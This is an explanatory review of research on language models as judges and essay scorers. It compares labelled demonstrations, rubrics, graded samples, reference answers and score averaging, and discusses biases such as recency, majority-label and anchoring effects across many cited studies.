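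Without demonstrations, GPT-4o gave nearly half of the answers a different rating when it rated them a second time. Its ratings became more consistent as the researchers added demonstrations, but stopped improving after 128. The researchers also had GPT-4o compare evaluations it had written with and without demonstrations. It increasingly preferred those written with demonstrations, even after the researchers corrected for its tendency to favour certain positions and labels.

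Neither result shows that GPT-4o came closer to an expert's standard, because no expert took part. GPT-4o wrote the ratings and reasons in the demonstrations and also decided which evaluations were better. A judge can become more consistent by imitating its own earlier habits, including bad ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Song and colleagues measured only consistency and GPT-4o's own preference, though they could have compared the ratings with the known answers to the maths problems.

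Adding more demonstrations hardly affected consistency when most of them contained only a problem and an answer, without the evaluation. This supports the idea that the model was imitating its earlier ratings.

### Seven labelled pairs or a rubric

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models from Alibaba on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The models received either a plain prompt, three to seven demonstrations (pairs labelled with the correct verdict), or a rubric written for the part of the benchmark being tested. The researchers also tested the plain prompt with the models' "thinking" mode on, which makes them reason at length before answering.

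The table shows the improvement over the plain prompt in percentage points, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled pairs | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | 8.2 times plain prompt |
| Rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | 1.3 times plain prompt |
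| Reasoning, nothing added | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 | 1.8 times plain prompt |

For the two larger models, the rubric and the seven labelled pairs helped about equally, but the pairs required over six times as much computation because the model had to read them all. The smallest model benefited much more from the pairs, partly because they showed it what an answer looked like, as the harmlessness demonstrations may have done for PaLM 2. With the plain prompt, the smallest model failed to give its verdict in the required format for 3% to 7% of items, depending on the part of the benchmark. The pairs almost eliminated these failures, while the rubric raised the failure rate to between 6% and 16%.

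The methods differed more on safety questions than the averages suggest. On these questions, the largest model chose correctly 84.2% of the time with the plain prompt, 87.7% with thinking alone, 91.7% with seven pairs and 95.3% with the rubric. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety judgments depend on a policy, and a model can't work out what a particular policy allows just by thinking harder. Their rubric spelled out what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, where a careful judge can check the answer, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%, while neither the pairs nor the rubric raised it by more than about two points.

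The experiment did not combine reasoning with labelled pairs or a rubric. Many current models reason before they answer, so labelled pairs or a rubric may help them less than they help a model that answers immediately.

### One sentence or one scored response

A more recent comparison, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on RewardBench 2. Each of its 1,753 questions came with four responses, one of them correct. The judge scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10. It got a question right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

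The standard prompt listed general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. In one condition, the researchers added a one-sentence criterion for the question's category. For maths, this was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps were correct and the final answer was accurate.

In other conditions, the researchers added an example, which was a different question with a response and its score out of 10. The example response was correct in some conditions and incorrect in others, and one condition included one of each. As a control, they tried an example from a different category. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy when it scored each response once and when the researchers averaged eight scores per response.

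| Added to the prompt | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| Correct response with score | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Incorrect response with score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| Criterion and incorrect response | Not reported | 82.6% |

The criterion helped whether the judge scored once or eight times. The scored responses helped by 0.7 to 2.1 points with one score and made almost no difference with eight. The judge did slightly worse with both the criterion and an incorrect response than with the criterion alone. The same happened with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which was 81.5% accurate with the criterion alone and 79.2% accurate with both or with neither.

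The written criterion's apparently clear win came from comparing two additions that contained different kinds of information. The researchers wrote the criterion, whereas the example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself, which had scored that response once with the standard prompt. If GPT-5.4 had given an incorrect maths answer 8 out of 10, the example would have shown that score with nothing to indicate the mistake. The experiment therefore tested whether one of the model's own scores helps it use a scale, not whether an expert's scores convey the expert's standard.

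The control condition supports this reading. Accuracy was 72.4% whether the example was a correct response from the same category or one from a different category. If the examples had taught GPT-5.4 what matters in a category, the same-category example should have helped more. On maths questions, accuracy was 61.2% with no example, 67.8% with a maths example and 68.0% with an example from another category. Lail and Markham conclude that the benefit comes from a general anchoring of the scale. There may also be no benefit at all, because the overall gain of 0.7 points is only about 12 questions and the overall accuracies are uncertain by about two points in either direction.

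Even a well-anchored scale could earn little credit on this benchmark, because only the order of the four scores matters.

### How far the one-sentence criterion carries

The experiment favored the criterion, because the researchers knew each question's category and could attach the matching sentence. An expert may not be able to do this in practice. RewardBench 2's safety category tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and the safety criterion was an instruction to check for exactly that. People who use chatbots do not label their questions, so somebody would have to sort them first, and some would receive the wrong criterion. The experiment did not test a mismatched criterion or a prompt with all five criteria.

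The benchmark's correct answers also depend less on taste than those in most grading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) favours tests of accuracy over human preferences, which it describes as subjective. Programs checked whether responses followed formatting instructions, and majority voting helped settle the maths answers. One sentence may be enough to tell a strong model to check the arithmetic, but it is much less likely to convey how original an essay must be to earn a 5.

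Lail and Markham fixed the wording of their criteria before collecting any results, so they could not have kept only the sentences that worked. But they tried only one wording for each category, and its effect depended on the model. The maths criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths questions from 74.9% to 79.2% with eight scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, accuracy in the same category fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. That is about 25 more mistakes on the 183 maths questions, too many to attribute to chance. Sonnet improved in other categories, so its overall accuracy still rose from 82.7% to 83.4%.

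The paper does not explain this fall. Perhaps Sonnet was already checking the final answer and the criterion made it give too much weight to neat-looking steps, though this is only a guess. An expert who adds a sensible rule should still check the model's verdicts on some graded items, because a rule that improves one model's verdicts can make another's worse.

Both authors work for Composo AI, an evaluation company. They have published their code, which makes the results easier to check. But they collected data in a single round, on one benchmark, with the models' reasoning turned off.

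### Averaging scores instead of adding examples

Averaging eight scores produced the largest gain in the experiment, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and required neither a criterion nor an example. Averaging three scores achieved about 70% of that gain. Averaging eight cost about five times as much as scoring once, whereas a criterion adds only a few words to the prompt.

A model's scores vary from one attempt to the next, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Averaging several scores removes some of that variation. It also breaks many ties, which may matter more here. With one score per response, GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of questions, and the benchmark counted them all as mistakes. With eight scores per response, it produced ties on 4.5%.

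Much of the 9.8-point gain could come from avoiding ties rather than from judging better. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss decided it, GPT-5.4 would be right 81.9% of the time with one score and 83.8% with eight, a gain of 1.9 points. Some ties probably did not include the correct response, so the actual gain with coin tosses would be larger. The criterion's gain with a single score could also come from avoiding ties, which fell by 3.0 points while accuracy rose by 3.0. With eight scores, the criterion reduced ties by 1.3 points and raised accuracy by 2.1, so it must also have improved some choices.

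Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives a finer score without the computation of a second attempt. Suppose a model gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another response a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but their averages are 7.4 and 7.1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores calculated from the probabilities usually did better. The advantage shrinks when a model reasons first, because it then tends to put nearly all the probability on one score.

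This may explain why averaging failed for PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues had the model write 16 explanations for each choice and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low temperature and to 72.8% at the highest. They already used the probabilities of the two answers, so they had few ties to break. They also compared the 16 explanations with a single one written at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. They suspect that the more random explanations were worse. Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4's accuracy with a single score hardly depended on temperature, so the randomness did little harm in their experiment.

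Combining the choices of several models does not add information about what the expert wants. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, took a majority vote of eight different models and compared it with human preferences. The vote matched those preferences about as often as the best single model did, at 47.9% against 48.1% in one comparison and 50.4% against 50.3% in another. A small Qwen model trained for the study on human preferences did better than the vote. The eight models evidently shared some errors about what people wanted, and correcting those errors required information from people.

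### Tests by other researchers

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) also found that criteria help models choose between responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of responses with and without a checklist of criteria generated for the task. On summaries, the checklist raised the judge's kappa with human annotators from 0.61 to 0.68. On writing requests, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge first marked both responses against every criterion and then gave an overall verdict. That procedure gave the judge more work as well as more information, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. DeepSeek-V3 is also an older model now.

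The evidence on demonstrations is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models compare their own responses with those of other models. Adding demonstrations changed the win rate of the judges' own responses by at most four points. The judges could have changed many verdicts without changing that rate, and the test did not measure whether the verdicts were right. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), 20 examples improved three OpenAI models by about 3 to 4 points over no examples. GPT-5 nano, the newest, went from 48.7% to 51.5%.

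Examples seem to have a clearer effect when a model judges one response at a time. *UDHRBench* (2026) had chatbots decide whether each of 3,356 responses was consistent with human rights, and compared their verdicts with human labels. It tested a minimal prompt, detailed instructions, and the same instructions with four examples.

With instructions alone, Gemini caught about 900 of the 1,098 responses that people had labelled as violations and wrongly flagged about 195 acceptable ones. With the examples, it caught about 892 and wrongly flagged 145, a modest improvement. Grok also flagged fewer acceptable responses with the examples, about 135 instead of 153, but it caught only 840 violations instead of 869, so it was slightly less accurate overall. The researchers conclude that examples mainly changed how strict the models were, and helped most when a model had been too strict or too lenient.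 Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar change in strictness among models that moderated Bluesky posts.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers gave each model one example of every possible rating, choosing examples on which the human raters had agreed. In most cases this barely improved the model's agreement with people, but when Claude 3 Sonnet rated the fluency of summaries, agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Poor judgment alone can't easily explain the initial figure, since random guessing on a five-point scale would match about 20% of the time. Claude was probably using the scale quite differently from the human raters, and one example of each rating may have been enough to show it roughly what each rating meant.

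If the model's scores were only too high or too low overall, the expert could correct them afterwards, for instance by subtracting a point from each. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested corrections that stretched and shifted a model's scores to fit a set of human-rated items. The corrections were unreliable with fewer than about 40 items. Putting human-rated items in the prompt as demonstrations worked better. An expert with 20 graded responses should therefore probably show them to the model before calculating a correction from them.

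Twenty examples may be more than necessary. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the results changed little after three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

When a judge sees only a few examples, their mix of verdicts matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge four examples and varied whether one, two or three of them had the verdict "yes". The mix biased the judge's later verdicts, more in one direction than the other. An expert who picks four favourite responses, all of them good, could make a judge more generous without meaning to.

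## Language models scoring essays: rubrics, graded samples and copied scores

Scoring essays is harder than picking the better of two responses, because the judge has to match the expert's scores. It therefore tests whether the judge has learned how strictly the expert grades, as well as how the expert ranks essays. Essay scoring is also convenient to study because public collections include the essays, rubrics and human scores. Researchers can take a few graded samples from a collection, have a model score other essays from it, and change only the prompt. The widely used Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) collection has about 15,000 essays.

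### Quadratic weighted kappa

Most studies of automatic essay scoring report the quadratic version of weighted kappa. It compares the judge's average squared miss with the average one would expect after shuffling the judge's scores among the essays:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared miss) / (average squared miss after shuffling)

Here are three invented judges who score the same four essays.

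| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Cautious judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Generous judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Constant judge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The cautious judge is off by one point on two essays, so its average squared error is 0.5. Pairing its scores with the expert's at random would raise that to 1.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. The generous judge never matches the expert but gets a slightly higher kappa, because its scores are as spread out as the expert's. Kappa penalises scores that are too high or too low overall, but a judge can raise it by using more of the scale.

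### Removing the samples or the detail of the rubric

The most direct comparison of samples and rubrics on essays is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) built a scorer for university admissions interviews and then tried it on two sets of ASAP essays, one about patience and one about laughter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored each quality of an essay, such as organisation, using a separate prompt that contained the rubric for that quality and three samples that humans had scored low, medium and high.

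In one test the researchers removed the samples. In another they kept them but replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one. The table gives the overall kappa with human scores.

| | Essays on patience | Essays on laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric, three samples | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Detailed rubric, no samples | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Generic rubric, three samples | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Two human raters with each other | 0.620 | 0.530 |

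On both sets, removing the graded samples lowered kappa more (by 0.130 and 0.160) than using the generic rubric did (by 0.077 and 0.120).

The two removals were not equal, though, because the model lost all of its samples but only part of its rubric. The generic version still described every score. On the laughter essays, for example, a 4 meant that the response was "adequate and meets expectations" for the quality in question. Since the researchers never removed the rubric altogether, the result shows only that three samples helped more than the details missing from the generic version, not that they helped more than a whole rubric.

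Much of the difference comes from one quality, conventions, which covers things like spelling and punctuation. Without samples, kappa for conventions fell by 0.127 on the patience essays and 0.261 on the laughter essays. With the generic rubric, it rose by 0.024 on the patience essays and fell by 0.071 on the laughter essays. For the other qualities, kappa fell on average by 0.131 without samples and 0.110 with the generic rubric on the patience essays, and by 0.139 and 0.129 on the laughter essays. The paper reports no margins of error, and gaps this small between the two conditions could easily be due to chance.

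Conventions may be unusual because a language model hardly needs a rubric to recognise a spelling mistake. It does need some indication of how many mistakes a 12-year-old can make and still earn 2 marks out of 3, and a few graded essays provide that.

Scored examples helped GPT-5.4 much less on RewardBench 2, but the model had scored those examples itself, and only the order of the scores counted. Huynh and colleagues used samples that people had scored, and measured agreement with people's scores. They also designed their prompts around three samples, which may have made the scorer depend on the samples more than it would have under another design.

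A more detailed rubric doesn't always help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) tested openly available models without graded samples and found that they generally scored separate qualities of an essay better when the prompt gave a few keywords than when it gave full guidelines. An expert who has written a page of guidelines could easily test a shorter version against some graded essays.

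### Current models with a rubric and no samples

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example of what a rubric can leave out. Several recent models scored essays by English learners, from a collection called ELLIPSE, using the same written criteria and no samples. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human score 14% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%. A single human rater matched the score from the other raters 51% of the time.

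The models mostly scored too harshly. Human raters gave 36% of their scores at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, while none of these three models gave more than about 4%. These models and Jev, the model that returns a choice with a probability, agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.38) than with the human raters (0.18), so the four largely shared a standard that differed from the raters'.

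The models' severity is partly due to rounding. Nearly half of the human scores were averages that fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. But rounding can't explain the scores of models that almost never used the top two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that aren't in the criteria, such as how literally to take a description of the best grammar as native-like.

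The result for Perplexity's Decider doesn't fit this explanation. Decider, another model that returns choices with probabilities, read the same criteria and matched the human scores 47% to 51% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked the question. So a model could get close to the raters' level without samples, though nobody has explained how Decider did it. The researchers propose repeating the test with sample essays for each level, which would show whether the samples close the gap for the other models.

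Models can be too severe, but the Llama models that Huynh and colleagues tried on interviews were too generous. A few graded essays are therefore useful for checking a model, even if they never go into its prompt.

### The most common score and the last score

Samples can also distort scores. A model may tend to give the score that is most common among the samples (majority-label bias) or the score of the last sample (recency bias). If a prompt contains essays scored 5, 5 and 2, in that order, majority-label bias would pull the next score toward 5 and recency bias toward 2. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, looked for both biases in essay scores after researchers had described them in models that classify text as positive or negative.

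Yoshida used 72 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, with equal numbers that experts had rated high, medium and low. Six versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored every essay with 118 prompts, which produced 50,976 ratings. One prompt had no samples. The others covered every possible sequence of one, two or three samples, each rated high, medium or low, with three sets of essays for each sequence. These models are now obsolete, but few later experiments have varied the samples so thoroughly.

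The order of the graded samples strongly affected GPT-3.5's scores. With the same mix of samples, ending with a high one instead of a low one raised scores by 0.27 to 0.38 points, depending on the version, when Yoshida's results are converted to points on the five-point scale. For the GPT-4 versions, it changed scores by at most 0.06 points.

The evidence for majority-label bias was weaker. With the last version of GPT-3.5, scores were slightly higher when more of the samples were low-scoring, after Yoshida controlled for which sample came last. Perhaps weak samples made the essays look better by comparison, as strong refund requests made others look worse to DeepSeek. The analysis could also have missed a pull toward the middle score. Several medium samples might lower the scores of good essays and raise those of poor ones, and these changes would cancel out in the overall average.

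Recency bias sometimes improved agreement with the experts. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to score too high without samples, and it agreed better with the experts when the last sample had a low score. The November 2023 version tended to score too low, and the same order reduced its agreement with them. An order that works well may be correcting one error with another, so there is little reason to expect it to work on the next model.

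### What newer models show

Larger and better-trained models seem to be less susceptible to these biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models classified the sentiment of a text after seeing four examples, unevenly split between the labels. The more common label had less influence on bigger models and on models trained to follow instructions. Together with the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this suggests that the biases are partly a weakness of small models. But the difference between a 4 and a 5 for an essay is much easier to blur than sentiment, which has two possible answers and fairly clear cases.

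The biases haven't disappeared. Before building their final scorer, Huynh and colleagues tried different sets of samples with the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters). The model scored nine qualities at once in interview answers about consoling a grieving friend.

| Samples in the prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
| One low | 0.278 |
| One high | 0.257 |
| Three low | 0.329 |
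| Three high | 0.280 |
| One low, one medium, one high | 0.363 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 |
| Four high | 0.212 |

The best set had one sample from each part of the range. Low samples helped more than high ones, presumably because the model was too generous to begin with. The researchers noticed that with four samples, agreement fell and the model's scores leaned heavily toward the last sample's score, but they don't report by how much. They also seem to have listed every mixed set from low to high, so the table can't show what a different order would have done.

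Some of the differences are too small to show exactly which set of samples works best. Three low-scoring samples did nearly as well as a balanced set, and both did much better than no samples. Other models may benefit from more than three, since some later judges did. Cleaning up the transcripts and scoring each quality in a separate prompt helped even more, raising kappa from 0.363 to 0.533.

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in essays from Austrian school-leaving examinations. Models guessed the grade of each sample and then learned the correct one before grading a new essay. When the samples ran from the best grade to the worst, the models graded new essays too low, as recency bias would predict. The researchers therefore also tried the reverse order and mixed orders.

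A model that grades a whole class in one conversation may create the same problem even if no one chooses samples. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) tested GPT and Grok models on software engineering coursework. Changing the order of submissions in the grading history affected the final ranking about as much as removing the history. Grading each essay in a new conversation with the same samples at least exposes every student to the same bias.

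### Fixed samples against similar ones

Someone with a large store of graded essays could give the model the ones most similar to the essay being scored. This did worse than a fixed set in both the Austrian study and the interview study. With the three most similar interview answers as samples, kappa was 0.292, compared with 0.363 for the fixed low, medium and high samples. Adding one similar answer to the fixed set gave 0.305. The best variant using similar answers replaced the fixed sample in the same part of the range with a similar answer, and reached 0.329.

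One reason is that similar answers often don't cover the whole scale. Human raters gave 85% of the interview scores as 4, 5 or 6 out of 7. Even three samples picked at random would all fall in that range about 61% of the time. The model would then have no example of a 2 and little basis for recognizing one.

Similar wording can also hide an important difference. When Huynh and colleagues used an embedding model to group sentences by meaning, it put sentences about moving toward a grieving friend with sentences about walking away, though the two have opposite implications for empathy. A judge who copies the score of a similar answer could be badly wrong, much like the people who knew the rule for classifying imaginary animals but went by resemblance to a familiar animal instead.

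Examples similar to the new case worked better in content moderation, where judges often made a simpler decision and could draw on 15 or more precedents. When the prompt has room for only three examples, choosing ones that cover the scale seems to help more than choosing ones that resemble the new essay.

### An earlier score on the same work

A score can influence a judge even when it comes with no example. Suppose a student revises an essay that scored 2.1 out of 5, and the judge receives the new version with the old score still attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an attached score affects a judge when the score contains no information.

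The experiment used 20 texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first condition gave the model only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added a statement that the text was a revision. The third also added the number of the attempt and a "prior score", which was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting the text. The text itself never changed. The models made about 185,000 usable judgments.

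Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the attempt number and prior score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. Three other models had average drops below 0.1, and the drop for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, could have been zero. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The models are all at least a year old, and the drops followed no clear pattern by model size, so it is hard to predict how a newer model would behave.

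The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the attempt number appeared only alongside it, and a model might score a fourth attempt lower whatever the earlier score was. On one story examined more closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told only that the story was a revision, and 4.36 when given a prior score. But a prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. If the model's scores were being pulled toward the prior score, the 1.0 should have lowered them more. On this story, the presence of a failing score seems to have mattered more than its size.

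Whether the models made a mistake is also debatable. They had no information showing that the scores were random, and a sensible human marker might look harder for faults after learning that a colleague had failed the work. In Murphy's 1979 experiment, examiners who re-marked scripts agreed more closely when they could see the earlier marks. Taking the earlier mark into account may make the second more accurate if the first marker is competent, but it makes the second mark much less useful as a check on the first.

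Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the prior score had mixed results. In a test on one summary, the prior score lowered the model's rating by 0.43 points with no added instruction, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 with an instruction to analyse the text step by step. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but either one still lowered the rating.

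The warning worked better for choosing categories. GPT-4.1 checked 219 messages for compliance with a company's rules, with and without an incorrect earlier label. The label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label, although the label's true effect could have been a few points either way. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

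An expert can still have good reason to give judges graded samples. A random prior score contains no information about the work it is attached to, so any change it causes is either an error or an improvement by chance. A graded sample is a different piece of work that the judge can read, and the judge can learn something about the expert's standard from its score. If a generous judge becomes stricter after seeing what the expert considers a 3, the sample has had its intended effect.

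Exemplars can shift a judge's scores without biasing them, so the expert has to check whether the shift brings the judge closer to expert scores on other essays. It did with the interview samples, where kappa rose from 0.215 to 0.363. Recency bias is different because reordering the same samples changes the scores without adding any information about the standard.

### Choosing samples by clustering

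An expert who picks samples by hand can easily choose several that resemble one another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) chose samples more systematically for a judge of short stories. Human raters had scored 97 stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The researchers set aside a fifth of these as possible samples and grouped them with k-means clustering, which puts items with similar numbers together. They used the groups to pick five, seven or ten representative stories for the prompt.

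A moving but simple story has different scores from a complex but cold one, so the two would probably end up in different groups. Choosing from every group makes it less likely that one score dominates the samples, which should limit majority-label bias. It also gives the judge examples of stories that are strong on one quality and weak on another. Clustering doesn't affect recency bias, because some story still has to come last. One could reduce that bias by shuffling the samples several times and averaging the resulting scores, though this takes more computation.

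The judge's scores correlated at 0.644 with the average human ratings on the remaining stories, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier judge that used GPT-4o without samples. This is weak evidence that clustering helps, because the new judge also used different models and the researchers didn't compare clustered samples with random ones. The new judge also combined the best configuration for each quality, which the researchers chose on the same stories they used to calculate the correlation. They call the 0.644 figure "likely optimistic".

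The judge then did poorly on new stories. It compared 60 pairs, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. It chose the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs (98%), while human readers gave the reasoning models' stories only 55% of their votes. The readers disagreed widely, so no judge could have matched them all. However, they leaned slightly against one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, whose stories the judge chose in 19 of 20 pairs.

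Shorter sentences went with higher scores from the judge, especially for engagement. Sentence length can't fully explain the scores, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length. Clustering chose samples by their scores, so they varied in the five qualities that people had rated, but not necessarily in sentence length, style or the kind of author. If the best samples also had the shortest sentences, the judge could have learned to reward short sentences, much as the marker in the invented example saw three essays and rewarded length.

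Nobody has tested whether that happened here. The researchers didn't run the same judge without samples on the new pairs, so the judge's preference with samples could equally have come from the models. The original stories were also older and differed more in quality, which made them easier to tell apart. An expert who reuses a set of samples on a new kind of writing should grade a few of the new pieces first, even if the judge did well on the old ones.

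## Reference answers against rubrics

A reference answer responds to the same question the judge is grading, so the judge can use it to check a student's facts as well as to learn the expert's standard. A graded essay can show how strictly the expert marks, but it can't show whether the next student's facts are right.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the 2023 expense for someone who leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge who thinks the answer is the $3,000 she paid in 2023 will mark every correct response wrong. Scored answers to other accounting questions might show this judge how much working to expect, but they wouldn't correct the mistake.

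A rubric can contain the same fact, for instance by awarding a mark for $7,875. It also lists what matters to the expert, whereas a judge with a reference answer sees a complete response and has to work out which parts matter. But a judge using a rubric may overlook anything the expert forgot to list.

### Correct, irrelevant and wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six language models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models acted as judges with different reference answers in the prompt.

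The table shows kappa with the experts' verdicts. It covers questions that GPT-4o could answer, so the researchers could also use its correct answers as references. Each figure is uncertain by 0.06 to 0.08 in either direction.

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
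| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

Correct references helped the judge whether a person or GPT-4o wrote them, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The human-written references also had an advantage because the experts could see them while marking the responses, so a judge given the same reference was using the same source as the experts it had to match.

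An answer to a different question, which is much like an exemplar of full-mark work, helped the judges little or not at all. Overall kappa was slightly higher than with no reference, but it was lower in both question groups that Krumdick and colleagues report separately. This suggests that references helped mainly through the facts they contained, and very little by showing what a thorough answer looks like. However, the prompt presented the irrelevant answer as the reference for the current question, which may have confused the judges. A correctly labelled exemplar might have helped more.

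Judges given wrong references did worse than judges given none. A judge that followed the wrong references strictly would have failed every correct response and nearly every incorrect one, giving a kappa of about zero. The actual kappa was 0.21, so the judges probably often trusted the wrong answer but sometimes relied on their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores become unreliable when a reference contradicts what the judge model has learned. That is a problem when the expert is right and the model is out of date, perhaps because an accounting rule has just changed.

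### References that the judge writes itself

A professional who spends an hour on each answer needs about a month of full-time work to write 160 of them. Having the judge write its own references would save that time, but it works only on questions the judge can already answer. When GPT-4o used its own answer to pick the correct response from a pair, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not.

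Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o could without one. These models are old, and current ones could presumably answer more of the questions unaided. Judges would then need an expert's answer for harder questions, where errors in a model's answer are also harder to spot.

Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Krumdick and colleagues checked MT-Bench's GPT-4 reference answers to its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

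### A direct comparison with rubrics

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reference answers with rubrics on a benchmark called ComplexEval. The basic part of ComplexEval contains 1,056 pairs of responses to requests in 12 areas, such as coding and open questions, and one response in each pair is known to be better. Six models scored each response separately. A model's verdict on a pair counted as correct only if it scored the better response more than half a point higher.

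| Judge | No aid | Reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14% | 69.81% | 66.89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24% | 73.98% | 69.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52% | 70.64% | 70.80% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62% | 72.62% | 70.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32% | 72.89% | 72.72% |
| o4-mini | 73.58% | 76.33% | 74.15% |

References helped more than rubrics for five of the six models. On average, references raised accuracy by 3.0 points and rubrics by 1.0. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, the two aids differed by only about two pairs of responses, which is effectively a tie.

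In this part of the test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references and a model also wrote the rubrics, so the results can't show whether an expert should spend time writing one or the other. DeepSeek-V3 gained more from the references than any other judge, even though they were its own answers. Perhaps it benefited from working out an answer before grading. This fits GPT-4o's high agreement with experts when it used its own answers to questions it could answer.

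The two aids also contained very different amounts of information. Each reference answered one question, whereas a single rubric covered a whole area. The rubric for open questions gave 45% of the weight to factual accuracy, 20% each to completeness and clarity, 10% to language and 5% to originality. It shows that facts matter most, which is information a language model probably already had, but it contains none of the facts needed to check an answer.

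A rubric for a particular kind of task may help much more. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests models on long financial tasks, a structured rubric raised the correlation between a model judge's scores and expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. Part of this gain probably arose because the human graders applied the rubric too. Someone without financial expertise also wrote the prompt for quality scores, so the judge had little guidance without the rubric.

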